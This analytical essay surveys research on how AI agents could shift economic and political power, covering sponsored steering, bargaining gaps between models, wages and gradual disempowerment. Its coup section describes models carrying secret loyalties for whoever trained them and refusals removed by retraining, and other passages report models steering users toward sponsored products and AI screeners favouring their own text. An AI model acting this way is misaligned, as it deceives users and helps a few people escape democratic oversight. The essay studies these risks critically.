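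Users can defend themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short additions to the user's request. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. But this helps only users who suspect a problem and read the answer before a purchase is made. An agent that books a flight by itself may never show the user the alternatives.

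An operator's instructions also affect how a model describes products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chat models recommended books, some of them sponsored. Without an instruction to persuade, the models described sponsored and unsponsored books similarly. When told to persuade, they used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often, and added warnings about the unsponsored ones. They rarely made outright false claims, so a law against fraud would not stop most of this steering.

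Customers who bring their own agent to a shop or booking site may still be subject to the site's power if it makes that agent work badly. Shahidi and colleagues compare agents supplied by a platform to rented bowling shoes, which are convenient and suit the venue but which customers can't take elsewhere. The platform could give its own agent better data and slow down or block everyone else's, so a sensible customer might choose the platform's agent because it gets more done, even though it is less loyal. Kapoor and colleagues want competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking outside agents, which goes beyond minimal regulation.

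They also admit that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company that starts by serving users may later stop doing so. They therefore want agents that run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, using models that anyone can download. The user could then keep her agent even if the company behind it changed its business.

### Power without many people's cooperation

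Even agents that are perfectly loyal to their owners could concentrate power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many other people, who can refuse. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If agents could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

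Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen:

- Loyal replacements: a leader replaces staff who might refuse an illegal order with AI that obeys the leader.
- Secret loyalties: someone involved in training a model makes it secretly serve them, and the government or army later adopts it.
- Exclusive access: a few people in a company or government use much better AI than anyone else for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

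The need for cooperation protects against plots because each additional participant might expose them. If each person involved has an independent 1% chance of exposing a plot, one that needs 1,000 people has only a 0.004% chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has a 90% chance. Giving the other 990 jobs to agents would not restore the protection if the agents were copies of one model, since they would probably all obey or all refuse. Someone who controlled enough of them could come close to creating a singleton, even with millions of agents taking part.

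Developers could train agents to refuse to help with a coup. Such an agent might be more dependable than a soldier, because nobody can threaten its family or offer it a promotion. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this training, along with outside checks for secret loyalties. But whoever controls a model's training can also remove the refusals, so the safeguard works only if the people who might abuse the model cannot change it unnoticed. It also matters how much agents can do in the physical world, because as long as police and soldiers are human, some of them can still refuse to take part.

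The government's opponents might have agents too. Equally capable agents could help them find security flaws, expose secret plans or organise a strike, so the argument about exclusive access is weaker if many groups have good models. Whether opponents would have such agents depends largely on the availability of open models.

### How far open models spread control

Someone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it even if the developer changes its policy or goes out of business. Open models can also help people who never use them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a credible open model forces closed suppliers to offer better terms even if it has no market share, because customers could switch to it.

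Open models are now good enough to make that threat believable for many tasks. A revised version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reports that independent testers placed the open model Kimi K3 close to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at its release, though the strongest closed models still did better in some comparisons.

Customers have also begun to switch to open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives figures for OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to models from many companies. From May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the text on OpenRouter. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (small chunks of text), compared with $0.23 for open models, which performed about 90% as well. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American developers had only 23% of the traffic.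 This figure leaves out other closed models, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 80%, but the change is large. The four developers' total traffic still grew, so open models gained share mainly by taking most of the new demand.

OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so these figures probably overstate how readily most customers would move. A business that has written its instructions, safety checks and workflows for one model may have to redo much of this work for another. Suppose a small firm spends $1,000 a month on a closed model. At average 2025 prices, an open model would save it about $876 a month. If switching costs $20,000, the firm would need 23 months to recover the money. A firm that spends $100,000 a month would recover it in about a week. Large customers can therefore threaten to leave, but a supplier can offer them a private discount and keep charging small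 ones the full price.

Customers may also care more about quality than price. *State of AI* (2026) analysed usage on OpenRouter and found that models that cost 10% less were used only 0.5–0.7% more. This is weak evidence that customers ignore prices, because it compares different models, and better models tend to cost more. The study also found that closed models tended to be used for more valuable tasks, and open models for large volumes of cheaper work. Open models probably restrain prices least for the hardest tasks, where a closed supplier may have no comparable rival.

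Open models have few developers, too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured requests for popular open models that companies host for others. The top two model families, both from DeepSeek, accounted for 57% of the requests it compared, so the effective number of developers in that sample was no more than about three. DeepSeek has less power over its users than a closed supplier with the same share, because other companies can host its models and nobody has to accept an update. But it alone decides whether to publish its next model. Kapoor and colleagues warn that platform companies are unlikely to welcome agents that use the companies' own open models to take revenue from their platforms, and that Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules.

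Open models and price competition therefore do most to spread control at the model layer. Open models also help a little with hardware, since a customer can move a downloaded model from one cloud company to another. But the most capable models are too large for most people's own computers, so users still have to rent chips, and five companies own most of those. A marketplace that blocks outside agents can block one running on an open model as easily as any other. Open models don't disperse ownership of agents either, since the company with 500,000 agents could run them all on a free model and spend the savings on more agents.

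Open models can also both reduce and increase the danger of a coup. They make it harder for a small group to have exclusive access to capable AI, though a group with 100 times as many chips could still run 100 times as many agents as its opponents. But anyone who can download a model can also retrain it to remove its refusal to help seize power.

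## Who gains and who loses

Open models give more people access to agents, but having an agent does not guarantee a share of what agents produce. A person's agent may keep losing to better agents, or she may have lost her job to one.

A society can get richer while most of its members get poorer. If agents made a town of 1,000 people $10 million a year better off in total, everyone might gain $10,000. But the total would be the same if 50 people gained $400,000 each and the other 950 lost about $10,500 each. Economists sometimes count the second outcome as an improvement too, because the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but nothing in the market makes them do so. Evidence that agents would increase total wealth is therefore not enough to show that the gains would spread widely.

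### Better and worse agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran among its San Francisco staff in December 2025. Each of the 69 volunteers got $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the messaging system Slack without consulting anyone. Afterwards, the volunteers exchanged the goods in person.

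Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, meaning that participants carried out the deals their agents made. There were 186 of these deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. The random assignment in the mixed runs let Anthropic compare the models without the results being skewed by keener traders choosing the better one.

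| | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About two more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher, but possibly by luck |
| Fairness of deals, as rated by participants (4 is balanced) | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

The average item cost about $20, so the price differences came to 12–13%. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices, so people could not make up for a weak model with tougher instructions.

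People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. The group is too small to rule out that people noticed a little. But participants could compare their results from all four runs when ranking them, whereas in an ordinary market, as Baronchelli points out, people see only the deal they got.

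Haiku's users may still have been better off than with no agent. Most volunteers said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The volunteers were AI company employees trading with colleagues, so they were probably more enthusiastic than the public. Their agents also faced no professional sellers trying to exploit them.

When an Opus seller obtained a higher price, the buyer paid the difference, so the total gain did not change. Such differences could still add up to a lot for individuals. An agent that saved 12% more on purchases with negotiable prices would save $2,400 a year for a household that spends $20,000 on them and $24,000 for one that spends $200,000. If a subscription to the agent cost $5,000, only the second household would buy it. Better agents could therefore increase inequality even if companies offered them to everyone at the same price.

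### People who write for themselves

Someone without an agent could be at a disadvantage before any bargaining starts if other people's agents prefer text written by machines. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested for this preference using 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a description by a person and others by five language models. The same five models then chose between a human description and a machine one, seeing each pair in both orders.

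*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 77–95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. If a model were choosing, a seller who wrote her own advertisement would therefore have lost to a similar product with GPT-4's advertisement at least three times in four, although a reader can learn little about the product from the wording.

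This argument needs the human judges, because the machine descriptions might simply be better. That may be true of scientific abstracts. In an earlier version of the paper, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) reported that people also chose GPT-4's abstracts more often than human-written ones, and called the evidence of bias for abstracts inconclusive. The judges in that version were a small group of research assistants.

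A seller can avoid the disadvantage by having a model write her advertisement, which costs very little today. Laurito and colleagues compare this cost to a tax on taking part in the market. Żatuchin found no sign that models preferred their own text to other models' text, and estimated that any such preference was probably at most about four percentage points. If so, the seller doesn't need to know which model her customers use. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question because he owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but he used public data. The quality of the writing model still matters, since the models chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions only 55–76% of the time.

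All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and later research has had mixed results. Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied models that screen job applicants. According to a summary in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), the models preferred résumés they had written themselves to human-written ones 67–82% of the time. This gave candidates who used the employer's model a 23–60% better chance of being shortlisted. But a comparison with human-written résumés cannot show whether a model prefers its own writing or machine writing in general. Żatuchin cites a 2026 test of 20 AI judges on texts of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other text.

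AI screeners may also penalise people for expressing distrust of AI. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested screeners on versions of a résumé that expressed different attitudes to AI. Most models ranked the sceptical version lowest, although it was professional in tone and stressed checking results and keeping people accountable. Employers could reduce some of these biases by rewriting all applications in one style before comparing them, but they have no reason to do so if they don't know about the biases. In one experiment that Żatuchin cites, such rewriting cut models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half.

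### Why gains from trade do not guarantee a living wage

Wages matter much more to most people than the price of a second-hand bike. Supporters of agents often respond to fears about jobs by citing comparative advantage, the principle that explains why it is worthwhile for Salib and Goldstein's lawyer to hire a slower accountant. The table shows how much an AI and a worker could each do in an hour spent entirely on one task.

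| | Contracts drafted | Customer queries answered |
|---|---|---|
| AI on one server | 20 | 40 |
| Worker | 1 | 4 |

The AI gives up half a contract for every query it answers, while the worker gives up only a quarter. Both can therefore gain if the worker answers queries and the AI drafts contracts.

But this doesn't determine how much the worker earns. If the server costs $20 an hour, the AI can draft a contract for $1 and answer a query for 50 cents, so the worker could earn at most $1 an hour from contracts or $2 from queries. She earns more by specialising in queries, as the principle implies, but she can't live on $2 an hour.

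More generally, if a machine does the job equally well:

Highest wage = price of an hour of computing × hours of computing needed to replace an hour of work

Here that is $20 × 0.1, or $2. An employer has little reason to pay more, no matter how long the worker trained or how much she needs the money. A $15 minimum wage would not help her keep this job, because the employer would use the server instead.

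### What could keep wages up

Wages could stay higher if computing were scarce. Suppose drug companies found such valuable uses for servers that the rent rose from $20 to $400 an hour. The worker could then earn up to $40. But if better software let the AI answer queries with a tenth of the computing, that limit would fall to $4. Scarcity would protect her wage only as long as the price of computing rose at least as fast as the amount needed to replace her fell. Scarcity would also bring large profits to the few companies that own most of the hardware.

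Buyers may also prefer people for some work. Many parents would want a human teacher, and few fans would pay to watch robots play football. The cost of computing would not limit wages for such work, but workers' total income would depend on how much of their money buyers spent on it. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year today and workers receive 60. If agents raise output to 1,000 and buyers spend 10% of it on human work, workers receive 100. That is two-thirds more than today, even though their share has dropped from 60% to 10%. If buyers spend only 2% on human work, workers receive 20, a third of what they receive today.

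Finally, agents may be unable to do some tasks. Suppose a building inspector spends nine hours on paperwork for every hour on site, and agents take over the paperwork. She can now do ten inspections in the time one used to take. If lower prices lead customers to order ten times as many inspections, there is as much work for inspectors as before. If they order only twice as many, inspectors' total hours fall by four-fifths. The remaining work might pay well at first because few people can do it, but people who had lost other jobs would have good reason to train for it.

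### Employment evidence up to 2026

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company, which cover millions of American workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no similar gap.

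Employers mainly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Base pay has changed less than employment. This is compatible with computing costs limiting wages, since employers can stop hiring more easily than they can cut pay. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly helps workers do their jobs.

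Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. The 19% gap combines these two changes, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young people in the more exposed occupations lost their jobs. For example, someone who became a nurse instead of a programmer would widen the gap without ever being unemployed.

Other causes may explain part of the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work. But they found that it shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and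 they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

National figures suggest a modest effect so far. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found a decline among young workers in the most exposed occupations, according to NACE's *The Impact of AI on the Early Career Labor Market*. The bank calculated that even if everyone affected had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022. The problem could still be serious for these workers, because they are a small part of the workforce. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) puts June unemployment at 5.7% among recent graduates and 4.1% among all workers.

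EPI's *Class of 2026* names a low rate of hiring as a major cause of graduates' difficulties. A general slowdown in hiring would hurt young people most even without AI, because they are looking for their first jobs. There is therefore strong evidence that some young workers are finding it harder to get started, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. The evidence also covers all kinds of AI, not just agents that can do whole jobs, which companies have only recently begun to use.

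### A model in which stronger agents bring no benefit

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach a more extreme conclusion in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*. In their mathematical model, a fixed amount of money circulates among traders, and each trader always divides its spending in the same proportions. A trader's long-run benefit is the money it holds times the benefit it gets per dollar spent.

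If two traders buy everything from each other, each ends up holding half the money. If one starts spending only on its own products while the other keeps buying from it, the first eventually holds all the money. The first therefore keeps buying from the other only if the other's products give it at least twice as much benefit per dollar as its own.

Cai and colleagues then consider two very powerful AIs and two humans. They assume that every buyer, human or AI, gets more benefit per dollar from either AI than from either human. The AIs therefore never buy from the humans, and money that humans spend on the AIs never comes back to them. A human who kept buying from the AIs would eventually run out of money, so the humans trade only with each other. In the model, this leaves them neither better nor worse off than if the AIs did not exist.

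This result depends heavily on the assumption about benefit per dollar. In the earlier example, the worker could offer to answer queries for 49 cents when computing costs 50, and an AI would get more for its money by hiring her. Cai and colleagues do not allow for such price cuts, so they exclude comparative advantage from the start. If prices can adjust, trade is more likely to continue at very low wages than to end.

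The result also depends on the model's assumption that spending proportions never change, so a person cannot buy a cure for a disease once and then go back to trading with her neighbours. The model also assumes that no person owns the AIs, so none of their income reaches humans through ownership. Finally, it assumes that humans can always support themselves as they did before, which might not be true if AIs bought up the land and energy they needed. The model is still useful for showing that cheap, excellent products are not enough, because people also need a continuing income to pay for them, and in the model they can get it only by selling something.

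### Falling prices and cheap expertise

Optimists reply that people may be able to buy a lot with a low wage if agents make most things cheap. Suppose a worker earns $4,000 a month and spends $1,600 on housing and energy and $2,400 on everything else. Her wage then drops to $2 an hour, or $320 for a month of 160 hours. If the price of everything else falls by 95%, she can buy the same things for $120, but she can no longer pay for her housing and energy. If housing and energy also become 90% cheaper, she needs only $280 and is slightly better off than before. But land in places where people want to live is unlikely to become that much cheaper.

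Cheap expert help is a more immediate benefit. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might pay an agent a few cents to check her lease. She would gain as a customer even if her wages didn't rise, and probably gain more than a rich tenant who already has a lawyer.

AI can also help less skilled people at work. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a large field study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity much more for novices than for experienced staff. But higher productivity doesn't guarantee more jobs for novices. An employer whose novices become twice as productive might serve more customers, or it might hire half as many novices. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, customer service is one of the occupations exposed to AI in which employment has fallen for young people but held up for older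 workers.

### Vouchers and computing allowances

Krier suggests public vouchers for people who cannot afford a good agent. They would work like Sweden's school vouchers and pay for agents in areas such as healthcare, education, legal representation and democratic decisions. Alternatively, everyone could receive a basic allowance of computing to use as they liked, so officials would not have to decide which needs were essential. Krier expects the cost to fall steadily, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

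Whether this would close the gap depends on what people use their agents for. If an agent explains a diagnosis correctly, it doesn't matter to the patient that someone else has a better agent, so a voucher for a good basic agent would solve most of the problem. In bargaining, however, the result depends on how the two agents compare. A voucher that paid for Haiku would not have protected anyone in Project Deal from people with Opus. Krier would not give generous vouchers for everyday disputes, such as those over parking, but Anthropic measured a gap in everyday bargaining.

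Giving everyone an equal computing allowance would narrow the gap between richer and poorer users but not close it. If each doubling of computing gives an agent the same extra advantage, someone who spends $10,000 a month on computing is about ten doublings ahead of someone who spends $10. Giving both another $100 a month would cut that lead to about six and a half doublings, and giving both another $1,000 would cut it to about three and a half.

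The phone comparison would be a good reply if agents became good enough that further improvement hardly mattered for ordinary deals. That might happen, since haggling over a used bike leaves little room for clever bargaining. A more advanced model is also not always the better trader. In the double auction that Struski and colleagues ran, GPT-5.4 realised less of the possible gain than its smaller version. Nobody yet knows whether the gap between Opus and Haiku would persist between two much stronger models.

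Krier also expects customers to identify and abandon agents that serve them badly, but Project Deal suggests that customers may not be able to tell which agents these are. A consumer organisation could help by sending several agents to make the same purchases and publishing the prices each one got.

Changing how people trade might work better than trying to give them equally good agents. If a seller has to offer everyone the same fixed price, a better agent can't get a discount by haggling. People can also share an agent. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition to negotiate with a polluting factory. If each resident contributed $1, they could spend $10,000 on representation as good as the factory's. Sharing works when people want much the same thing, but not when they compete for one flat or one job.

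Even if everyone had an equally good agent, people would still have unequal things to trade, including the entitlements they hold when bargaining starts. If computers can do someone's work for $2 an hour, the best agent cannot find her an employer who will pay $20 an hour for it.

### Shares in what agents earn

A computing allowance could replace part of a lost wage if people could rent it out. Renting out 100 server hours a month at $20 an hour would bring in $2,000, compared with $320 from a month's work at $2 an hour. The income would be highest when computing was scarce. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, the allowance would bring in only $100, though many other things would probably be cheaper too.

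Shares in companies would depend less on the price of one resource. Suppose that in the economy whose output grew from 100 to 1,000, workers receive 20 and owners receive 980. A public fund that owned a fifth of all companies and data centres would have 196 to distribute, more than three times what workers earn today. In this example, who owns the machines matters far more to most people than whether buyers spend 2% or 10% of their money on human work.

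People who need cash may sell their shares early, much as Krier's poor farmer sells the right to pollute. A fund could prevent this by paying everyone an income without letting them sell their stake. But the fund would first have to acquire that stake, probably through taxes or by requiring companies to issue shares to it. Both methods are compatible with minimal regulation of agents, since neither restricts what agents may do, but they are not compatible with a small state. They also require a government that continues to pay people whose work it no longer needs.

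Self-owning agents would complicate the plan because they have no shareholders. If they earned much of the economy's income, a fund that held shares in human-owned companies would get no share of that income, and the state would have to tax the agents or the computing they use.

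## Whether people would keep their influence

A public fund would pay people only as long as a government was willing to run it for them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that governments would stay willing once agents did most of the work. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if every AI followed its instructions and nobody planned a coup.

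### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence without trying, because institutions can't function without people. An army needs soldiers who will obey, a company needs staff and customers, and a religion needs believers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned influence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

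In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because someone needs their work.

Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they depended on them for taxes and military service. Ideas also depended on people, so those that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all these forms of dependence on people.

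| | What it needs from people now | What AI could supply instead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, and spending out of wages | Work, and a growing share of purchases |
| Culture | People to create, share and believe | Stories, companionship and an audience of other agents |
| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and general compliance | Taxes on automated firms, surveillance, weapons and administration |

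Oil states are a partial test of whether people would keep their influence if governments needed them less. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less answerable to them. Norway is an exception, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it isn't evidence of what a government would do if it needed none of these things.

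### How competition pushes people out

Institutions would probably stop needing people as a result of many small decisions. Suppose a wholesaler makes $30 profit on a $1,000 order that its agents handle alone. Having an employee approve each order for $20 would cost only 2% of the order's price but two-thirds of the profit. If a rival skips this approval, the wholesaler's managers may skip it too, even if they think approval is wise, as in the checking game.

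Kulveit and colleagues point out that the law often makes people even more expensive to employ, since employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for staff but not for software. Expectations can also speed up the change. A student who thinks agents will do most accounting by the time she qualifies has less reason to train as an accountant. Firms then find fewer good accountants and have more reason to use agents. Governments face similar pressure from rival states, especially in defence.

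People who lost their influence might still live well, as in Barnett's peaceful disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and compare it to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because agents outbid them for land and energy.

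### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to rely on the state to correct an economy that stopped serving them, because the economy also influences the state. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that gained from replacing people could do the same, and each success would give them more money for the next campaign.

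Even a successful correction can create a new weakness. If the state taxed agents and paid everyone an income, the government would depend less on its citizens' goodwill for tax revenue, and citizens who lost the government's goodwill would risk losing their income. This is a good reason to make the payments hard to withdraw, but a poor reason not to make them, because people with neither work nor payments would be weaker still.

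### Production networks that nobody controls

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tells a hypothetical story about how people could gradually lose influence over the economy. Companies adopt software that manages their staff, and the companies that automate most make deals fastest. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing increasingly trade with each other, until together they can produce everything they need. Critch calls this network a "production web".

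For a long time, people have little to complain about. The workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap. Regulators can't easily show that consumers are worse off, which is the usual test in American competition law. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people depend on the network for their basic needs and can't shut it down. The companies eventually use up something that people need and machines don't, such as farmland or drinking water.

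Critch then describes one version in which software replaces engineers before managers, and another in which the banks automate to keep up with the companies instead of being left behind. The ending stays the same because competition rewards faster production no matter who automates which step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Correcting or closing a single company would therefore achieve little, since others would take over its role.

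Full automation alone doesn't turn a company against people. A company whose agents were loyal to its shareholders could automate just as much, trade just as quickly and pay out its profits. Its shareholders would not want it to destroy their drinking water. In Critch's story, the companies' real goals are hidden in software that nobody fully understands, so the companies may not be loyal to their shareholders.

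Loyalty might not be enough either. Suppose a company with 1,000 shareholders earns an extra $1 million by draining an aquifer, which costs each of the million people who use it $10. The shareholders gain $1,000 each and lose at most $10, so an agent loyal to them would drain it. This is an ordinary externality, and governments already have laws against many such harms. The danger is greatest if the companies outgrow the governments that enforce those laws.

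Critch's story explains how the process could work but gives little idea of how likely it is. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually hands control to advanced AI and dies out as a result. This is a personal judgement, and someone could accept every step of the story as possible and still give a much lower estimate.

### How small differences in growth add up

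Competition doesn't have to be fierce to change who holds most of the resources. Suppose there are two equal populations of agents. The first reinvests everything and grows by 10% per period. The second spends some of its resources on people and grows by 9%. After *n* periods:

Second population's share = 1.09ⁿ ÷ (1.09ⁿ + 1.10ⁿ)

The last column of the table shows how the result changes if spending on people slows growth much less.

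| Periods | Second population grows 9% | Second population grows 9.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 29% | 48% |
| 200 | 14% | 45% |
| 500 | 1% | 39% |

If a period is a year, 500 periods take five centuries, and people have plenty of time to react. If agents can copy themselves so fast that a period is a week, the same 500 periods take less than ten years.

As in the earlier example of agents that own property, a falling share matters most for things that can't grow. After 100 periods of 9% growth, the second population is about 5,500 times its original size, so it could spend far more on people than it did at the start. But long before period 500, the two populations would be competing for a fixed amount of land and energy, and 1% of the total would then mean only 1% of that land and energy.

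The example also assumes that growth rates never change, that no agent moves from one population to the other, and that spending on people brings nothing in return. Above all, it assumes that nobody redistributes resources or enforces limits. If someone took about 0.45% of the first population's resources each period and gave it to the second, the two would stay equal. A law that made both populations spend the same amount on people would also keep them equal.

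Enforcement of such a law would have to last, even if it was imperfect. Suppose the law held almost all agents to 9% growth per period, but one in 1,000 escaped it and grew by 10%. The escapees would outnumber the rest after about 760 periods unless someone caught them first.

### Whether owners and voters would change the rules

People who own the agents could tell them to spend money on people, but nobody could give that order to agents that own themselves. Owners also live off their returns, which puts them in the same position as the slower population, since an owner who spends part of her income each year falls behind one who reinvests it all.

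The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that owning capital would preserve people's power during rapid technological change. His example, recounted by Kulveit and colleagues, is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed rich, so the example is better evidence that owners would lose influence than that they would become poor.

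Voters don't need to own anything to change the rules. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet many governments treat them well because they vote. Their example is a strong reply to the claim that people have influence only while institutions need their labour. But a government that had replaced its officials and soldiers with AI agents loyal to it could ignore an election. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this danger.

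Kulveit and colleagues suggest steps governments could take while people still have influence. Governments could require people to oversee critical decisions, restrict what AI may own, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation. They could also support AI delegates that represent people in negotiations too fast for humans to follow, and measure AI's share of the economy separately from that of labour and other capital, so that the public would notice it changing.

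Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to delay the problem but not solve it. The more a limit costs, the more reason firms have to evade it, and countries without the limit may grow faster. In one version of Critch's story, countries with strict rules either relax them or fall behind.

This argument may be too pessimistic about what countries can afford. Many rich countries spend a fifth or more of their national output on pensions, healthcare and other social programmes, and countries that spend less have not outcompeted them. Some of that spending pays for itself by keeping workers healthy, and that return would disappear if agents did the work. But in the example above, a levy of less than half a percent stopped the slower population's decline. The largest economies could probably sustain a much higher levy if they agreed on it before they depended on agents they could not control.

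### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that the gradual scenario would unfold so smoothly. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. He thinks people who lose their jobs or their freedom would organise, and their resistance could slow or redirect AI. Others would side with the companies that employ them, so he expects open conflict more than quiet decline. Fear alone might cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before very advanced AI exists.

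History partly supports Jedlička's view. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, though he acknowledges that such revolts often had only a short-lived effect. American screenwriters had more success in 2023, when they went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use. But the studios still needed writers, and a strike would put much less pressure on an employer whose agents could do all the work.

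Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to let a state suppress protest. If mass unemployment comes while most police and soldiers are still human, protesters could force a government to change course, but they may be too late if security forces are automated first.

Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and China's government keeps tight control over its companies, so neither has to follow the American path. Early choices can also be hard to reverse. A British law of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, with lasting consequences for the industry. Early protections for people might last too, but so might an early decision to let agents run a tax office or an army.

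He doesn't rule out disempowerment. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those already in power. His criticism therefore weakens the prediction of a smooth decline more than the worry that people would end up disempowered.

People will also resist only if they notice that they are losing influence and mind it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers limited evidence about a related problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from about a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or make personal decisions for them.

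About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of false beliefs, and severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average. People may therefore not object when an AI takes over their judgement, though some may knowingly prefer to defer to it.

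These figures describe risks within single conversations, and the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. The figures don't measure whether people have less say over companies or governments. Sharma and colleagues distinguish the risks they studied from the more permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Whether competition favours values people recognise

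Competition produced much of what people value, though the example with two populations treats concern for others only as a disadvantage. Millidge argues that affection, curiosity and anger at cheats evolved because they helped people and other animals survive. A group whose members help one another can often defeat individuals who act alone. He thinks agents could face similar pressures if none is much stronger than the rest, and if they meet repeatedly and remember who cheated.

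He also doubts that competition would make all agents alike. Plankton compete intensely for the same sunlight but remain very diverse, partly because when one type becomes common, others that can exploit its weaknesses do better.

A reputation for fairness could reverse the earlier result. If it brought the second population enough extra business to grow by 10.5% per period instead of 9%, that population would hold 61% of the total after 100 periods instead of 29%. The outcome depends on whether treating people well costs more than it earns.

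Cooperation among agents may do very little to preserve people's influence. A delivery agent needs other agents to trust it to pay its bills, but it needs people's trust only if they are its customers or suppliers, or can punish it. Agents could therefore build a highly cooperative society that leaves people out, as Millidge accepts. Similarly, people cooperate with one another on a huge scale, and some of that cooperation goes into factory farming, because animals such as chickens can't bargain or retaliate.

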